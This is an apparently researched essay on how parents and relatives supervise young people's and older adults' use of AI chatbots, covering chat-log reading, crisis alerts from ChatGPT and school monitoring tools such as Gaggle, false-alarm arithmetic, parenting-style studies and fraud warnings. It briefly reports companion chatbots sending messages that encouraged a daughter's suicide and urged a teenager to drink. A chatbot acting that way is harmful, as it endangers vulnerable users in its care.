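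Parents can miss crises in the same way. One parent in the Reddit study searched a child's phone after an incident of self-harm and found a companion app. Another found messages encouraging suicide in their daughter's chat history. Waiting for a child to speak up would be a bad policy for either family, since only a third of the children in the Common Sense Media survey who saw something not OK told a trusted adult.

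Some teenagers want more monitoring. In *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?*, a survey of 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17, depending on the area of life, 5.5% to 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and 8.5% to 23.8% thought their parents should monitor them less. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks. They may have seen their parents' lack of attention as a lack of interest.

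Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe research in which adolescents accepted their parents' authority over some matters but resisted it over things they regarded as personal. The argument for privacy starts from the fact that a chat log contains both. The girl's father has good reason to see the message in which she gives away her school's name, but he can't read it without also reading the one about a boy she likes. If she finds out he is reading her chats, she can delete them, open a second account or move to an app he has never heard of, and he'll know less than he did before.

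Reading chat logs is also a poor way to find reliance. The same Reddit study cites research in which parents treated a single mention of suicide or flirting as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. A father who skims last night's log will catch an explicit line, but a monthly summary would help him more with reliance if it showed that his daughter chats every night, later each week, and mostly about being lonely. It would also spare her having every sentence read. But the software that sorts chats by topic for the summary could file under "entertainment" a line like the one urging Ella to drink, which turned up among the mothers and teenagers on Character.AI.

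How closely a parent should monitor depends on the child's age and the danger. A parent loses little by openly reading all of an 8-year-old's chats, since a child that young is unlikely to expect privacy from the parent who set up the app. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall suspect that children comply more readily with rules that began before adolescence, which is another reason to start early. For a 14-year-old who seems all right, regular questions and a summary she knows her father sees are probably better than full logs, though no study has tested that for chatbots. Her father can tell her in advance what would make him read the rest, such as talk of hurting herself or plans to meet a stranger.

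Secretly reading someone's AI chats is hard to justify as a routine. It loses its advantage once the person notices, and a caregiver who finds something must either stay silent or admit how they know. When the person is an adult who can make their own decisions, the caregiver also has no parental authority to rely on. A caregiver with real reason to fear that the person will hurt themselves that night should look, and tell them afterwards. Most nights there is no such reason, and the caregiver may be asleep when a crisis happens. Automatic crisis messages are meant to fill that gap.

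## Alerts sent to a caregiver

An alert can reach the father of the 14-year-old even when he isn't checking anything and has no suspicions. Whether it helps his daughter depends on how often the software and the company's reviewers judge correctly, and on how he responds.

### From her message to his phone

Suppose the daughter types to ChatGPT at 12:40 a.m. that she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. A classifier, a program trained to sort text, scores the conversation for signs of serious danger. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the company, the conversation may go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer also sees serious danger, the company messages the father. He then has to wake up, read the message and respond in a way that helps her.

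OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes alerts that are on by default once a parent links their account to their child's and the child accepts. Software flags prompts that indicate serious self-harm concerns, and a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, the parent gets a text, an email or a push notification with links to crisis resources, but no transcript. OpenAI also notifies the parent if it bans the child's account over conversations about violence.

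OpenAI sends no alerts for an account that isn't linked to a parent's, or for anything a teenager types into another app or on a friend's phone. She can unlink her account at any time, although the linked parent will be notified. She can link to only one parent at a time, so if she is linked to her mother, who works nights with her phone in a locker, her father won't get an alert even if he is at home.

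The classifier can miss what a teenager means. Chatbots have more trouble with hints and gradually emerging intent than with direct statements, and a classifier reading the same text probably does too. Even direct statements don't always trigger an alert. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* got none when they wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Reviewers add delay and may dismiss a real crisis. If an alert is sent, a parent may miss it because their phone is silenced, respond by shouting at the teenager, or ignore it because the last two alerts were about a short story.

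These losses compound. If the classifier, the reviewers, the delivery and the parent each succeed nine times in ten, about 66 of every 100 crises on linked accounts end with a helpful parent present.

### Why most alerts can be false

False alarms are hard to avoid because true crises are rare. The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. Among 100,000 linked accounts, 100 teenagers have a true crisis in a given week and 99,900 don't.

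| Illustrative detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Crises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of crises, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 38% | 40 |

The first detector flags 1% of the teenagers who are fine and 90% of those who are not. Eleven of every twelve alerts are still false, because the teenagers who are fine far outnumber the others.

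Cutting false alerts by 90% raises the share of alerts that are correct to about 47%. A company can do this by building a better classifier. Raising the alert threshold is quicker, but it usually means missing more crises. In the last row, the alerts are still far more reliable than the first detector's, but the detector misses 40 teenagers in crisis instead of 10.

The assumed rate of crises is close to the only real figure available. According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. The estimate covers users of all ages, and an indicator in a conversation isn't the same as a crisis. Using 0.15% in the first row raises the share of true alerts only to 12%.

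A small team of human reviewers could greatly reduce false alerts. The first detector would send reviewers 1,089 conversations a week, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take four or five people. If they dismissed 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, parents would get 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones a week. But only six of 14 companies that sell monitoring software to schools reported having a human review team, according to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*.

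An alert that is 8% likely to be true is still useful. Before it arrived, the father should have put the chance that his daughter was in crisis that week at one in a thousand, and now he should put it at about one in twelve. Most parents would get up at night to check on their child at that level of risk. OpenAI made roughly this argument when it launched the alerts. It accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and judged that better than staying silent.

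The argument holds as long as a false alarm leads only to a parent knocking on a bedroom door. It weakens when false alarms repeat. If the first detector's errors fell at random, about 41% of families with no crisis all year would get at least one false alert that year, compared with 5% at the lower error rate. In practice, the same families, such as those of teenagers who write dark fiction, would get false alerts repeatedly, and those parents would be the first to stop reading them. The argument fails if a false alarm brings the police.

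Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's real numbers to replace the invented ones. When OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers in August 2026, Common Sense Media said nobody outside the company knew how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive or how often they failed to go out.

### What schools learned from Gaggle

American schools have used similar alerts for years. Companies such as Gaggle, Lightspeed and Bark scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Gaggle alone reported more than 235,000 self-harm and violence alerts in the 2020–21 school year, according to District Administration.

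The most useful numbers come from Lawrence, Kansas, because the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the monitoring software Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health", and staff summoned students from a photography class over suspected nudity, though their photos contained none.

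According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before alerting schools. A lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that contractors do this work. If the material is checked before schools are alerted, the two-thirds is what remained after human review.

The other third is much higher than the 8% in the table, but it covers a broader category, which could include alerts about bullying or a pupil who seemed unhappy. Lawrence officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 50, and all of them fell within those ten months, about 4% of the alerts concerned an imminent threat.

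Alerts can also involve a large share of children. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, Value the Markets' repost of an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, reports that nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about a tenth of the district's enrollment, set off a Gaggle alert in one year. At the district's arts school it was about one in four, presumably because art students write and draw more things that look alarming. The principal's office there called in one pupil over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counselor at another school in the district welcomed even the false alarms, because they gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know.

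An alert in Tennessee in 2023 led to a much harsher response. Friends had teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little room to treat the message as a bad joke. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended, and that he wished the incident had been a teachable moment.

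In Polk County, Florida, officers said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalization cases, about one for every seven alerts. The software probably helped to save some of these children, and a night in a locked ward probably made things worse for others. Nobody has published what happened to them afterwards.

Such gaps are typical. Researchers who studied these tools wrote in Time that no studies had looked at how many at-risk pupils the programs miss, and that nobody documents how schools and police respond or what happens to the pupils. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that the company devised the measure itself. Even if the figure is accurate, it amounts to about 1,160 lives a year, or roughly one for every 200 alerts at the 2020–21 rate.

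Some evidence supports alerts. K-12 Dive reports that school staff and health-care providers interviewed by the research organization RAND described cases in which an alert identified a pupil at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programs would have missed. A peer-reviewed study that used Bark's data, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, linked pupils' online activity to later suicide-related behavior. Warning signs therefore appear in text at least sometimes, but these studies can't show whether alerting an adult to them prevents harm.

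The Lawrence school district let its $162,000 Gaggle contract lapse in summer 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district then switched to another company's software that does the same kind of monitoring.

Alerts about chatbot conversations should produce fewer false alarms from history essays than school software does, because a child writes to a chatbot mostly in her own voice. But companion apps are full of role-play in which characters threaten, despair and die, and a classifier may handle that as badly as Gaggle handled the short stories. The strongest reason to expect home alerts to do less damage than school alerts is that they go to a parent, who can respond to a joke by asking the child about it. Some companies also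 alert people other than the parents, though. Lurye describes a girl who joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

### Single events and patterns

People who care about the same child can disagree about when to send an alert. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 Americans, five of them in a pilot, for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*. The main study had eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Each read excerpts from Character.AI conversations donated by 11 young people aged 13 to 21, and said what worried them, what they would accept and what they wanted the product to do.

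Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as one alarming thing appeared, such as a mention of suicide or flirting that went a step further. The experts considered whether the problem kept happening and whether it was getting worse. They mostly wanted the company to contact parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal intent or repeated self-harm. Most parents wanted to be told about more than that. Several wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters, and one wanted to know about "even the most minor conversation".

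For anything short of that, they preferred safeguards aimed at the young person. The chatbot could offer a hotline or a chat with a human professional, ask whether she had told an adult she trusted, or use the story to end a sexual scene instead of flatly refusing. Some participants imagined a neutral "lobby" character that would check on her after an intense conversation. Yu and colleagues didn't test any of these ideas.

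Yu and colleagues attribute the split between clinicians and parents to their roles. Clinicians learn to triage, and they know that teenagers say more when they don't feel watched. Parents are directly responsible for one child, usually have no clinical training, and want an alert that lets them step in the same night. Experience probably matters too. A psychologist has met many teenagers who wrote bleak things and were fine, while a parent may be reading such a sentence from her own child for the first time.

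The arithmetic partly supports the experts. Suppose the first detector in the table sent an alert only after flagging the same teenager on two separate days, and its errors on those days were independent. It would catch 81 of the 100 crises and raise about 10 false alarms, so 89% of its alerts would be true. Real errors aren't independent, since the girl who writes horror stories will be flagged on both days. More seriously, some crises last only one night. An explicit plan should trigger an alert the first time, while vaguer signs can wait for a pattern. Yu and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches.

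Parents and experts were closer on explicit suicidal statements than the summary suggests. One expert thought any mention of suicide should be reported, as in a counseling session, while another would offer a hotline after a passing mention and notify parents if it became a pattern. The two groups are also not clearly separate, because the researchers recruited the experts through an online panel and counted anyone who was both a parent and an expert as an expert. The sample is small, the interviews included no teenagers, and the results show what adults would want, which may not be what would work.

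Broad alerts would also be frequent. Sexual role-play appeared in about 15% of the app-days that Maheux and colleagues analyzed. At that rate, the parent of a child who used one app every day would get about one alert a week for sexual role-play, plus any about drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. A weekly summary is better suited to that kind of information, and to signs of emotional reliance.

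### What an alert should include

The parents in the study by Yu and colleagues wanted to know what the chat was about, what had triggered the alert and why. Participants also suggested including how often the problem had happened, a level of risk, and advice on how to raise the subject. One parent proposed color codes. Neither group wanted raw transcripts.

A useful alert to a parent might read: "At 12:40 a.m. your daughter wrote about wanting to die. A trained reviewer thinks she may be in danger now. Please go to her, stay with her, and call 988 if you're worried." (988 is the American crisis line.) The alert should include the time, because a message sent twenty minutes ago calls for a different response than one sent days ago. The alerts that ChatGPT sent Common Sense Media's testers left out the time. The alert should also say how likely it is to be false. If a company knows that half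 of its alerts are false, telling parents so would make them more likely to start with a question than an accusation.

Leaving the transcript out of the alert protects the girl's privacy and limits what can leak. When The Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records about school monitoring, they accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, according to The Independent. Anyone with the link could have read them.

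### Whether the young person should know

A supervised user should know in advance that alerts exist. On ChatGPT she has to accept the link to the caregiver's account, so she at least has a chance to find out. Schools have often been less open. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* describes software that scans pupils' public posts, usually without their explicit knowledge.

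One objection to alerts is that a teenager who knows about them will stop writing to the AI or write somewhere else. One expert told Yu and colleagues that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. This is a good argument against broad alerts, but it has less force against alerts reserved for emergencies, since counselors work under a similar rule and teenagers still talk to them. Some teenagers will hold back the message that would have triggered an alert, but keeping the alerts secret works only until the first one is sent.

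Telling a child at the moment of the alert is harder, and the school chatbot Alongside is one example of how to do it. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, when the software detects a possible risk, the chatbot first asks the pupil whether it has understood her correctly. If she confirms a serious problem, it asks questions to gauge the severity, directs her to a hotline and helps her write a safety plan, while an automatic message goes to school staff. If she denies it, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours.

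Asking the user first would identify many jokes and essays within seconds and give the adult better information. But a girl in danger might click "no" and then wait a day for a clinician, which is a long time. A product could ask and still send explicit statements straight to a reviewer, whatever she answers.

### When home is the danger

Alerts can endanger a user whose caregiver isn't safe. Suppose a girl writes that her father hits her when he drinks and that she wants to die. A system that looks for self-harm would detect the second statement and alert her father. Even without a transcript, he would know she had been talking about life at home. If she unlinked her account to prevent this, he would get a notification about that too.

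An alert can also endanger a child by what it reveals. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that school software may flag LGBTQ+ pupils for online activity related to their identity, and that they may then have to come out to caregivers or staff. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites a report that school monitoring has already exposed private details of pupils' sexuality. A parent who asks for alerts about sexual content could learn from one that his son is gay. Several of the experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted a high threshold for alerts, partly because they thought some parents would overreact or handle a sensitive disclosure badly.

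A human reviewer is the best safeguard here, because a person who reads the conversation can see who the girl is afraid of. But the reviewer also needs someone other than a parent to alert. Alongside sends its alerts to school staff, and one of the answers a pupil can choose is that she is worried about someone hurting her. When OpenAI launched its alerts, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it couldn't reach a parent during an imminent threat to life. That example doesn't cover a girl who is afraid of her father when he answers the call. Sending the police by default would repeat the worst of what happened in schools.

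A better option would be to let every teenager privately name a second adult when the accounts are linked, before anything is wrong. OpenAI already lets adults choose a trusted contact. The girl could name an aunt or a teacher, and a reviewer who saw signs of abuse could alert that person instead of her father. The same problem arises in adult care when the son who receives alerts about his mother's chatbot is also emptying her bank account.

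## The manner of supervision and the caregiver's own habits

Most caregivers are no danger to the person they look after, but they can carry out the same supervision well or badly. Suppose the father of the 14-year-old decides that her phone must stay in the kitchen overnight from ten o'clock. He can get it there in any of three ways. He can threaten to take it away for a month if he finds it upstairs. He can tell her it hurts him that she'd rather talk to a machine than to her family. Or he can say that she has been falling asleep in first period, ask what she would miss after ten, and offer her an extra half hour on Fridays.

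Psychologists call supervision autonomy-supportive when the caregiver gives a reason, takes the other person's view seriously and leaves some choice. Controlling supervision relies on pressure. Weinstein and Przybylski (2019), in *The Impacts of Motivational Framing of Technology Restrictions on Adolescent Concealment*, divide that pressure into external control, through threats and punishment, and introjected control, through guilt and shame. The remark about the machine is an example of introjected control, which a parent who would never threaten a child can easily slip into.

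*Exploring parental mediation trajectories and their associations with mental health and autonomy* treats autonomy as acting in ways one endorses, rather than as independence. A girl who leaves her phone downstairs because she wants to be awake for maths is acting autonomously in this sense, even though her father made the rule.

### Why a rule can backfire

The case for explaining rules comes mainly from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, children are more likely to adopt a rule as their own if their parents support their autonomy. This matters when nobody is enforcing the rule, such as at a sleepover.

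Reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to win back a freedom that feels threatened. A teenager can regain the freedom by doing the forbidden thing, and may also start to like that thing more. *A matter of style* argues that limits on media are especially likely to provoke this reaction because older children increasingly regard their media use as their own business.

If teenagers resist mainly because of how a parent speaks to them, the father's explanation should help a lot, but if they resist any limit on something they consider theirs, even a polite rule will annoy them. It is hard to decide between the two theories using studies of American-style "forbidden fruit" effects, because most of them measure only how much parents restrict.

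Parents can also be inconsistent, for example by enforcing the kitchen rule on Monday and giving in on Wednesday because they're tired. Giving in gets them a quiet evening, but it teaches the child that arguing works.

### Measuring style separately from rules

In *Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale* (2013), Patti Valkenburg, who had led the Dutch work on television mediation, and her colleagues present a questionnaire designed to measure how parents restrict media use as well as how often. They tested it on 761 children aged 10 to 14 and later questioned 499 of them again. A typical question asks what the child's parents do when they forbid a violent show. The child rates how true various answers are, for example that the parents would be angry if the child still wanted to see it.

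According to CcaM's *Parents* (2013), children whose parents restricted media in an autonomy-supportive way reported less family conflict and more helpful behavior, while those with inconsistent parents reported more conflict and antisocial behavior. These are correlations, although CcaM presents them as what happens when parents act in a certain way. The influence may also run the other way, since parents may give fewer patient explanations to a child who argues a lot.

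*A matter of style* reports on a follow-up that used the same questionnaire to survey 1,029 Dutch children aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart. At a single point in time, autonomy-supportive restriction was associated with less viewing of violent media and, through that, less aggression. Inconsistent restriction was associated with more of both, and controlling restriction had no significant link with either. But none of the three styles predicted violent viewing or aggression a year later. Talking with children about violent media, whatever the style, didn't weaken the link between viewing it and aggression either.

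A one-time survey of 762 parents found a similar pattern among younger children, aged 3 to 9 (Van Petegem, de Ferrerre and colleagues, 2019, *Parents' Degree and Style of Restrictive Mediation of Young Children's Digital Gaming*). Parents who restricted gaming more reported less defiance and less problematic gaming, but those who did so in a controlling style reported more of both. Parents with a low opinion of games tended to be more controlling, so alarm about a technology may lead parents to supervise it badly. All the answers came from parents, though, and exasperated parents may describe both themselves and their children harshly.

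Research on anxiety concerns parenting in general, but it tests the order of events over much shorter intervals. *Parenting and adolescent anxiety within families* compared each family with itself every two weeks. When parents were more autonomy-supportive than usual, adolescents were slightly less anxious at the time (standardised coefficients of -0.07 and -0.09), but not two weeks later. In the parents' reports, however, anxiety predicted less autonomy support two weeks later (-0.08), possibly because worried parents take over. *Overparenting, Parent-Child Conflict and Anxiety among Chinese Adolescents*, which followed adolescents in Hong Kong, found that conflict with mothers linked overparenting and anxiety in both directions.

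Controlling parents may also make secret use more likely. Weinstein and Przybylski reason that a teenager takes a threat as a sign that her parent doesn't trust her, which provokes reactance and leads her to hide more.

### Rules, reminders and warmth

*Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use* (Vossen, van den Eijnden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 studies, mostly of adolescents. All but three measured parenting and symptoms only once, and all but one relied entirely on young people's answers.

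Only eight of the studies looked at how parents handle internet use. Three of them measured rules set in advance about when, where and for how long the internet could be used. Two linked these rules to fewer symptoms of problematic use, and the third found no link. Reactive restriction was linked to more symptoms in both studies that measured it. Results for active mediation were inconsistent, perhaps because researchers defined it to include anything from using media together to discussing online safety.

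Warm parenting was a much more consistent correlate. All 15 studies of the parent-child relationship found fewer symptoms among young people who got on better with their parents. All 10 studies of family climate and most studies of affectionate, responsive parenting had similar results. But the individual correlations weren't necessarily larger than those for rules. In the largest study, of nearly 155,000 adolescents, the correlation between family support and symptoms was -.17. In a much smaller Dutch study, the correlation between rules and symptoms was -.25 in the first survey and -.16 in the second.

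Part of the pattern may come from how researchers define problematic use, because some questionnaires count quarrelling with parents over social media as a symptom. Ordering a child off her phone tends to start a quarrel, which Vossen and colleagues note could help explain the result for reactive restriction. Counting quarrels should also strengthen the link with warmth, since families that get on well quarrel less. Vossen and colleagues also suspect reactance, meaning that children resist the restriction, though Geurts and colleagues found that symptoms predicted later reactive restriction.

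Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 600 parents in Guangzhou and Macau for *Parenting Style and Child Internet Addiction in China*. Parents who combined warmth with firm limits reported fewer signs of internet addiction in their children (r = -.15), while harsh parents and permissive parents reported more (r = .25 for both). The survey can't show cause, but it doesn't support the idea that kind parents should drop firm limits.

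### The caregiver's own phone

A father who kindly explains a rule while scrolling through his own messages may undermine it. Researchers use "technoference" for devices interrupting time together and "phubbing" for ignoring someone to look at a phone.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Technoference and Child Problematic Media Use*, pooled 53 studies with 60,555 participants, whose average age was just under 14. Parents' distraction by devices correlated with children's problematic media use at r = 0.296 (95% confidence interval 0.259 to 0.331). If half of 200 children had problematic use, this correlation would mean that about 65 of the 100 with more distracted parents had it, compared with 35 of the other 100. The corresponding figures for restriction in the earlier table were 47 and 53, for a mix of outcomes that included aggression and substance use.

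The link could well be causal. Children may turn to a screen when a parent is too distracted to respond, take the distraction as rejection, or copy the parent's screen use at dinner. But the size of a correlation is weak evidence of causation, and there are good reasons to expect this one to be too high.

In the studies of phubbing that Vossen and colleagues reviewed, adolescents reported both their parents' habits and their own symptoms. A girl who is angry with her mother may exaggerate how often her mother is on the phone, and may also have more quarrels to report. Children's habits can also influence their parents', since a mother whose son stares at a screen through dinner may give up and look at hers. Parent and child may both use their phones heavily for the same reason, such as a tense home or long evenings with little else to do.

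The comparison with rules is also biased. Parents add rules when they are worried, which can hide any good the rules do by pushing the correlation towards zero. There is no obvious reason why worry would hide the harm done by a distracted parent. So distraction could have a larger correlation than rules even if the two had equally large effects.

Seven of the studies followed children over time, and their average correlation was lower, at 0.223. Zhang and colleagues suggest that children may adapt to distracted parents. A simpler explanation is that any two measurements tend to agree less when taken months apart. These correlations also link the parent's early behavior to the child's later problem without adjusting for problems the child had at the start.

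The correlation was 0.313 for "both parents" and about 0.21 for mothers or fathers alone. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a greater risk when both parents are distracted, but the larger figure seems to come from studies that asked about parents in general, so it may reflect the wording of the questions. Results also varied across studies far more than chance would explain (I² = 96.7%). Fifty of the 53 studies came from China, so the average may not fit families elsewhere.

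A small Dutch study offers a stricter test. *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use* (Geurts, Koning and colleagues, 2025) followed 315 young people, selected for having at most one symptom, for up to a year and a half. Parents' phubbing at the start had almost no correlation (.03) with who later developed symptoms. With usable outcomes for only 194 of them, the plausible range runs from about -.11 to .17, so a modest effect remains possible. Putting the phone away at dinner takes so little effort that a parent doesn't need to wait for better evidence.

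### From age 5 to age 17

The case for rules is strongest for small children, but most of the evidence comes from parents' own reports. Piotrowski (2017), in *The parental media mediation context of young children's media use*, analysed Dutch parents' reports on 934 children aged about 3 to 8. More than half of the parents said they almost never restricted content, while nearly 80% at least sometimes encouraged good content. Children whose parents encouraged educational programs and games used more of them and saw less violent content, and these were the strongest links in the study. The Seattle trial, which replaced violent programs for 3- to 5-year-olds, is better evidence that steering small children toward other programs works.

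For older children, the 2025 study by Geurts and colleagues is the most informative about age. Participants, aged 9 to 19 at the start, rated how strict their parents' internet rules were. About a third of those with usable outcomes later reported two or more symptoms. Strictness made no difference overall, but its effect depended on age.

At age 12.3, one standard deviation more strictness was associated with about 43% lower odds of developing symptoms, and the apparent benefit was larger for younger children. At age 15.7, it was associated with about 81% higher odds. Between those ages, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

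Those two ages mark where the result became statistically significant, not where rules stop working or start doing harm, and they would probably be closer together in a larger study. The estimated effect crosses zero at about age 14. The statistical model also assumes that the effect changes in a straight line with age, so the claim that rules help most at 9 and hurt most at 19 comes partly from that assumption.

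The confidence intervals at both ages nearly include zero, and older adolescents were more likely to drop out of the study. The surveys ran from April 2020 to January 2022, when the pandemic gave teenagers unusual reasons to be online. Strict rules are rare at 16, and parents who still have them may have noticed something that a symptom questionnaire did not detect.

Teenagers' own accounts fit a shift toward negotiation. The research company Savanta interviewed 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents for the British government before a month of restrictions on social media. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) compares a limit of 15 minutes per app, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and removing the apps. Families found the curfew easiest to enforce, most often described it as fair, and reported the most consistent improvements in sleep with it. The 15-minute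 limit led to the most arguments and requests for exceptions. Participants thought teenagers would accept rules more readily if parents introduced them early and explained them, and if their friends had to follow them too. Some families switched to a different restriction from the one Savanta had assigned, and all the benefits were self-reported, so the study can't show which rule works best.

Taken together, the evidence suggests a gradual change in the balance.

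| Age | Reasonable balance | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 to 8 | The caregiver decides, gives a short reason and offers something better to watch or play. | Most findings rest on parents' reports about television and games. |
| 9 to 12 | Firm rules about time and place begin before the first phone or account, and the child helps settle the details. | The preventive effect comes from one Dutch survey. The San Jose trial of a television budget covered only two schools. |
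| 13 to 15 | A few negotiated rules, mainly about the night, with more questions and talk. | The Dutch survey found no clear effect of rules, and no trial has tested negotiation. |
| 16 to 17 | Agreements replace most rules, and the caregiver steps in mainly when there is danger. | The signs that rules backfire come from a small group. |

The Dutch model estimates no effect on symptoms at the 14-year-old's age, but her father's kitchen rule is about sleep, which that study didn't measure. He could also agree on the hour with her friends' parents, as Vossen and colleagues suggest, so that she isn't the only one who goes offline at ten.

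### Whether style is only a marker

Parents may give calm explanations because things are already going well. It's much easier to negotiate with a cheerful 13-year-old than with one who has repeatedly lied about her phone. The studies of anxiety and aggression are consistent with this, since neither found that a better style led to a better outcome later.

The Dutch data are mixed. *Predicting Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use From Profiles of Internet-Specific Parenting Practices* (Geurts, Koning and colleagues, 2023) analysed four surveys of 400 adolescents and found that limits combined with a warm, autonomy-supportive style predicted fewer symptoms than limits without it. But in the 2025 study, which drew on the same research project, neither positive parenting nor involving the child in making rules changed the effect of the rules. The 2025 study included only adolescents who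 began with no more than one symptom, so family trouble that had already produced symptoms had less influence on the result. It also had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a small effect, and it measured the child's involvement by asking parents a single question.

The best evidence against the sceptic is a study that Van Petegem and colleagues describe, in which researchers watched parents and children aged 8 to 15 do a task together. More controlling behavior by parents predicted an increase in the children's excessive gaming a year later. Observers are less likely than an angry child to judge a parent's manner by the state of the relationship. Even so, difficult children may provoke controlling behavior, and their gaming might have worsened anyway.

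Random assignment can separate the effect of a caregiver's style from the effect of the kind of family that uses it. Weinstein and Przybylski randomly assigned 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds to read a story in which a supportive, threatening, guilt-inducing or neutral mother restricts a teenager's use of a new app. Participants imagined being the teenager and rated how much they would want to hide their use. They also described their own mothers, so the researchers could check whether teenagers with supportive mothers reacted differently. The study measured only what teenagers expected they would do after one conversation with a fictional mother.

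A trial could give every family the same rule, such as phones in the kitchen at 10 p.m., and randomly assign parents either to announce it or to explain and negotiate it. Researchers would record the conversations to check that the two groups differed, then measure sleep, hidden use and troubling exchanges over several months. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 families in each group. Researchers could not ethically ask parents to shame their children, so the trial would probably understate the harm of a truly controlling style.

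Researchers could also use the same 800 families to test the effect of parents' distraction. In a randomly chosen half of each group, parents would leave their phones in the kitchen as well.

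## Older adults who decide for themselves

Suppose a 78-year-old widow talks to a companion app every evening and her daughter is worried. If the widow can understand and weigh the decision to use the app, she can keep it. Her daughter has no right to delete it, whereas a father can restrict his 14-year-old's phone use even if she objects. Under English law, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that a person lacks capacity. The daughter can supervise only as far as her mother agrees, and her mother can change her mind.

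Agreeing to one kind of help doesn't mean agreeing to others. A widow who gives her daughter her password to fix a billing problem hasn't agreed to let her daughter read the chats. Her consent means little unless she knows what her daughter will see, what would make her daughter step in, and how to end the arrangement.

Relatives who help an older person can also take over without meaning to. They can show the person how to do something online, or they can do it themselves, which researchers call proxy use. The second is quicker, and many people prefer it. But if a daughter always books her mother's doctor's appointments, her mother never learns how, and the daughter may start choosing the times, then the doctor. A reasonable test of whether the help has gone too far is whether the mother could do the task herself and would like to.

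No trial appears to have tested how relatives should help older people with chatbots. The best outcome data come from studies of fraud, where researchers can check whether someone sent the money. The Star-Telegram's *Vanguard drops chilling scam warning for every investor* reports that Americans aged 60 and over made more than 201,000 complaints in 2025 and reported losing $7.7 billion, or about $38,000 per complaint.

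### How long a warning lasts

A daughter may first think to warn her mother about scams. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested how long such a warning works. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson covered five sales tricks, such as promising huge returns or claiming that time is running out. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, some adapted from real frauds. Three months later, half of those who had the lesson got it again in the other format.

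| Lesson | Willingness to invest in frauds right afterwards (1 to 10) | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 5.8 |
| Text, no reminder | 3.03 | 5.6 |
| Video, no reminder | 3.21 | 5.7 |
| Text or video, with a reminder at three months | Not yet reminded | 5.2 |

By six months, the effect had disappeared among people who got no reminder, while about a quarter of the original effect remained among those who got one. In the version published in 2022, Burke and colleagues say the benefit lasts "if, and only if" people get a reminder. The lesson didn't put people off investing in general, since six months later it had made no difference to their interest in legitimate offers.

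Even the reminder did almost nothing for the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests. Those in this group who had only read the text thought the frauds were less likely to lose them money than people who had no lesson did. This is only a subgroup result, but it suggests that a leaflet may not protect a struggling parent. The participants were 54 on average, and no real money was at stake. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which is tied to the body that regulates American stockbrokers, paid for the study and employed two of the four researchers.

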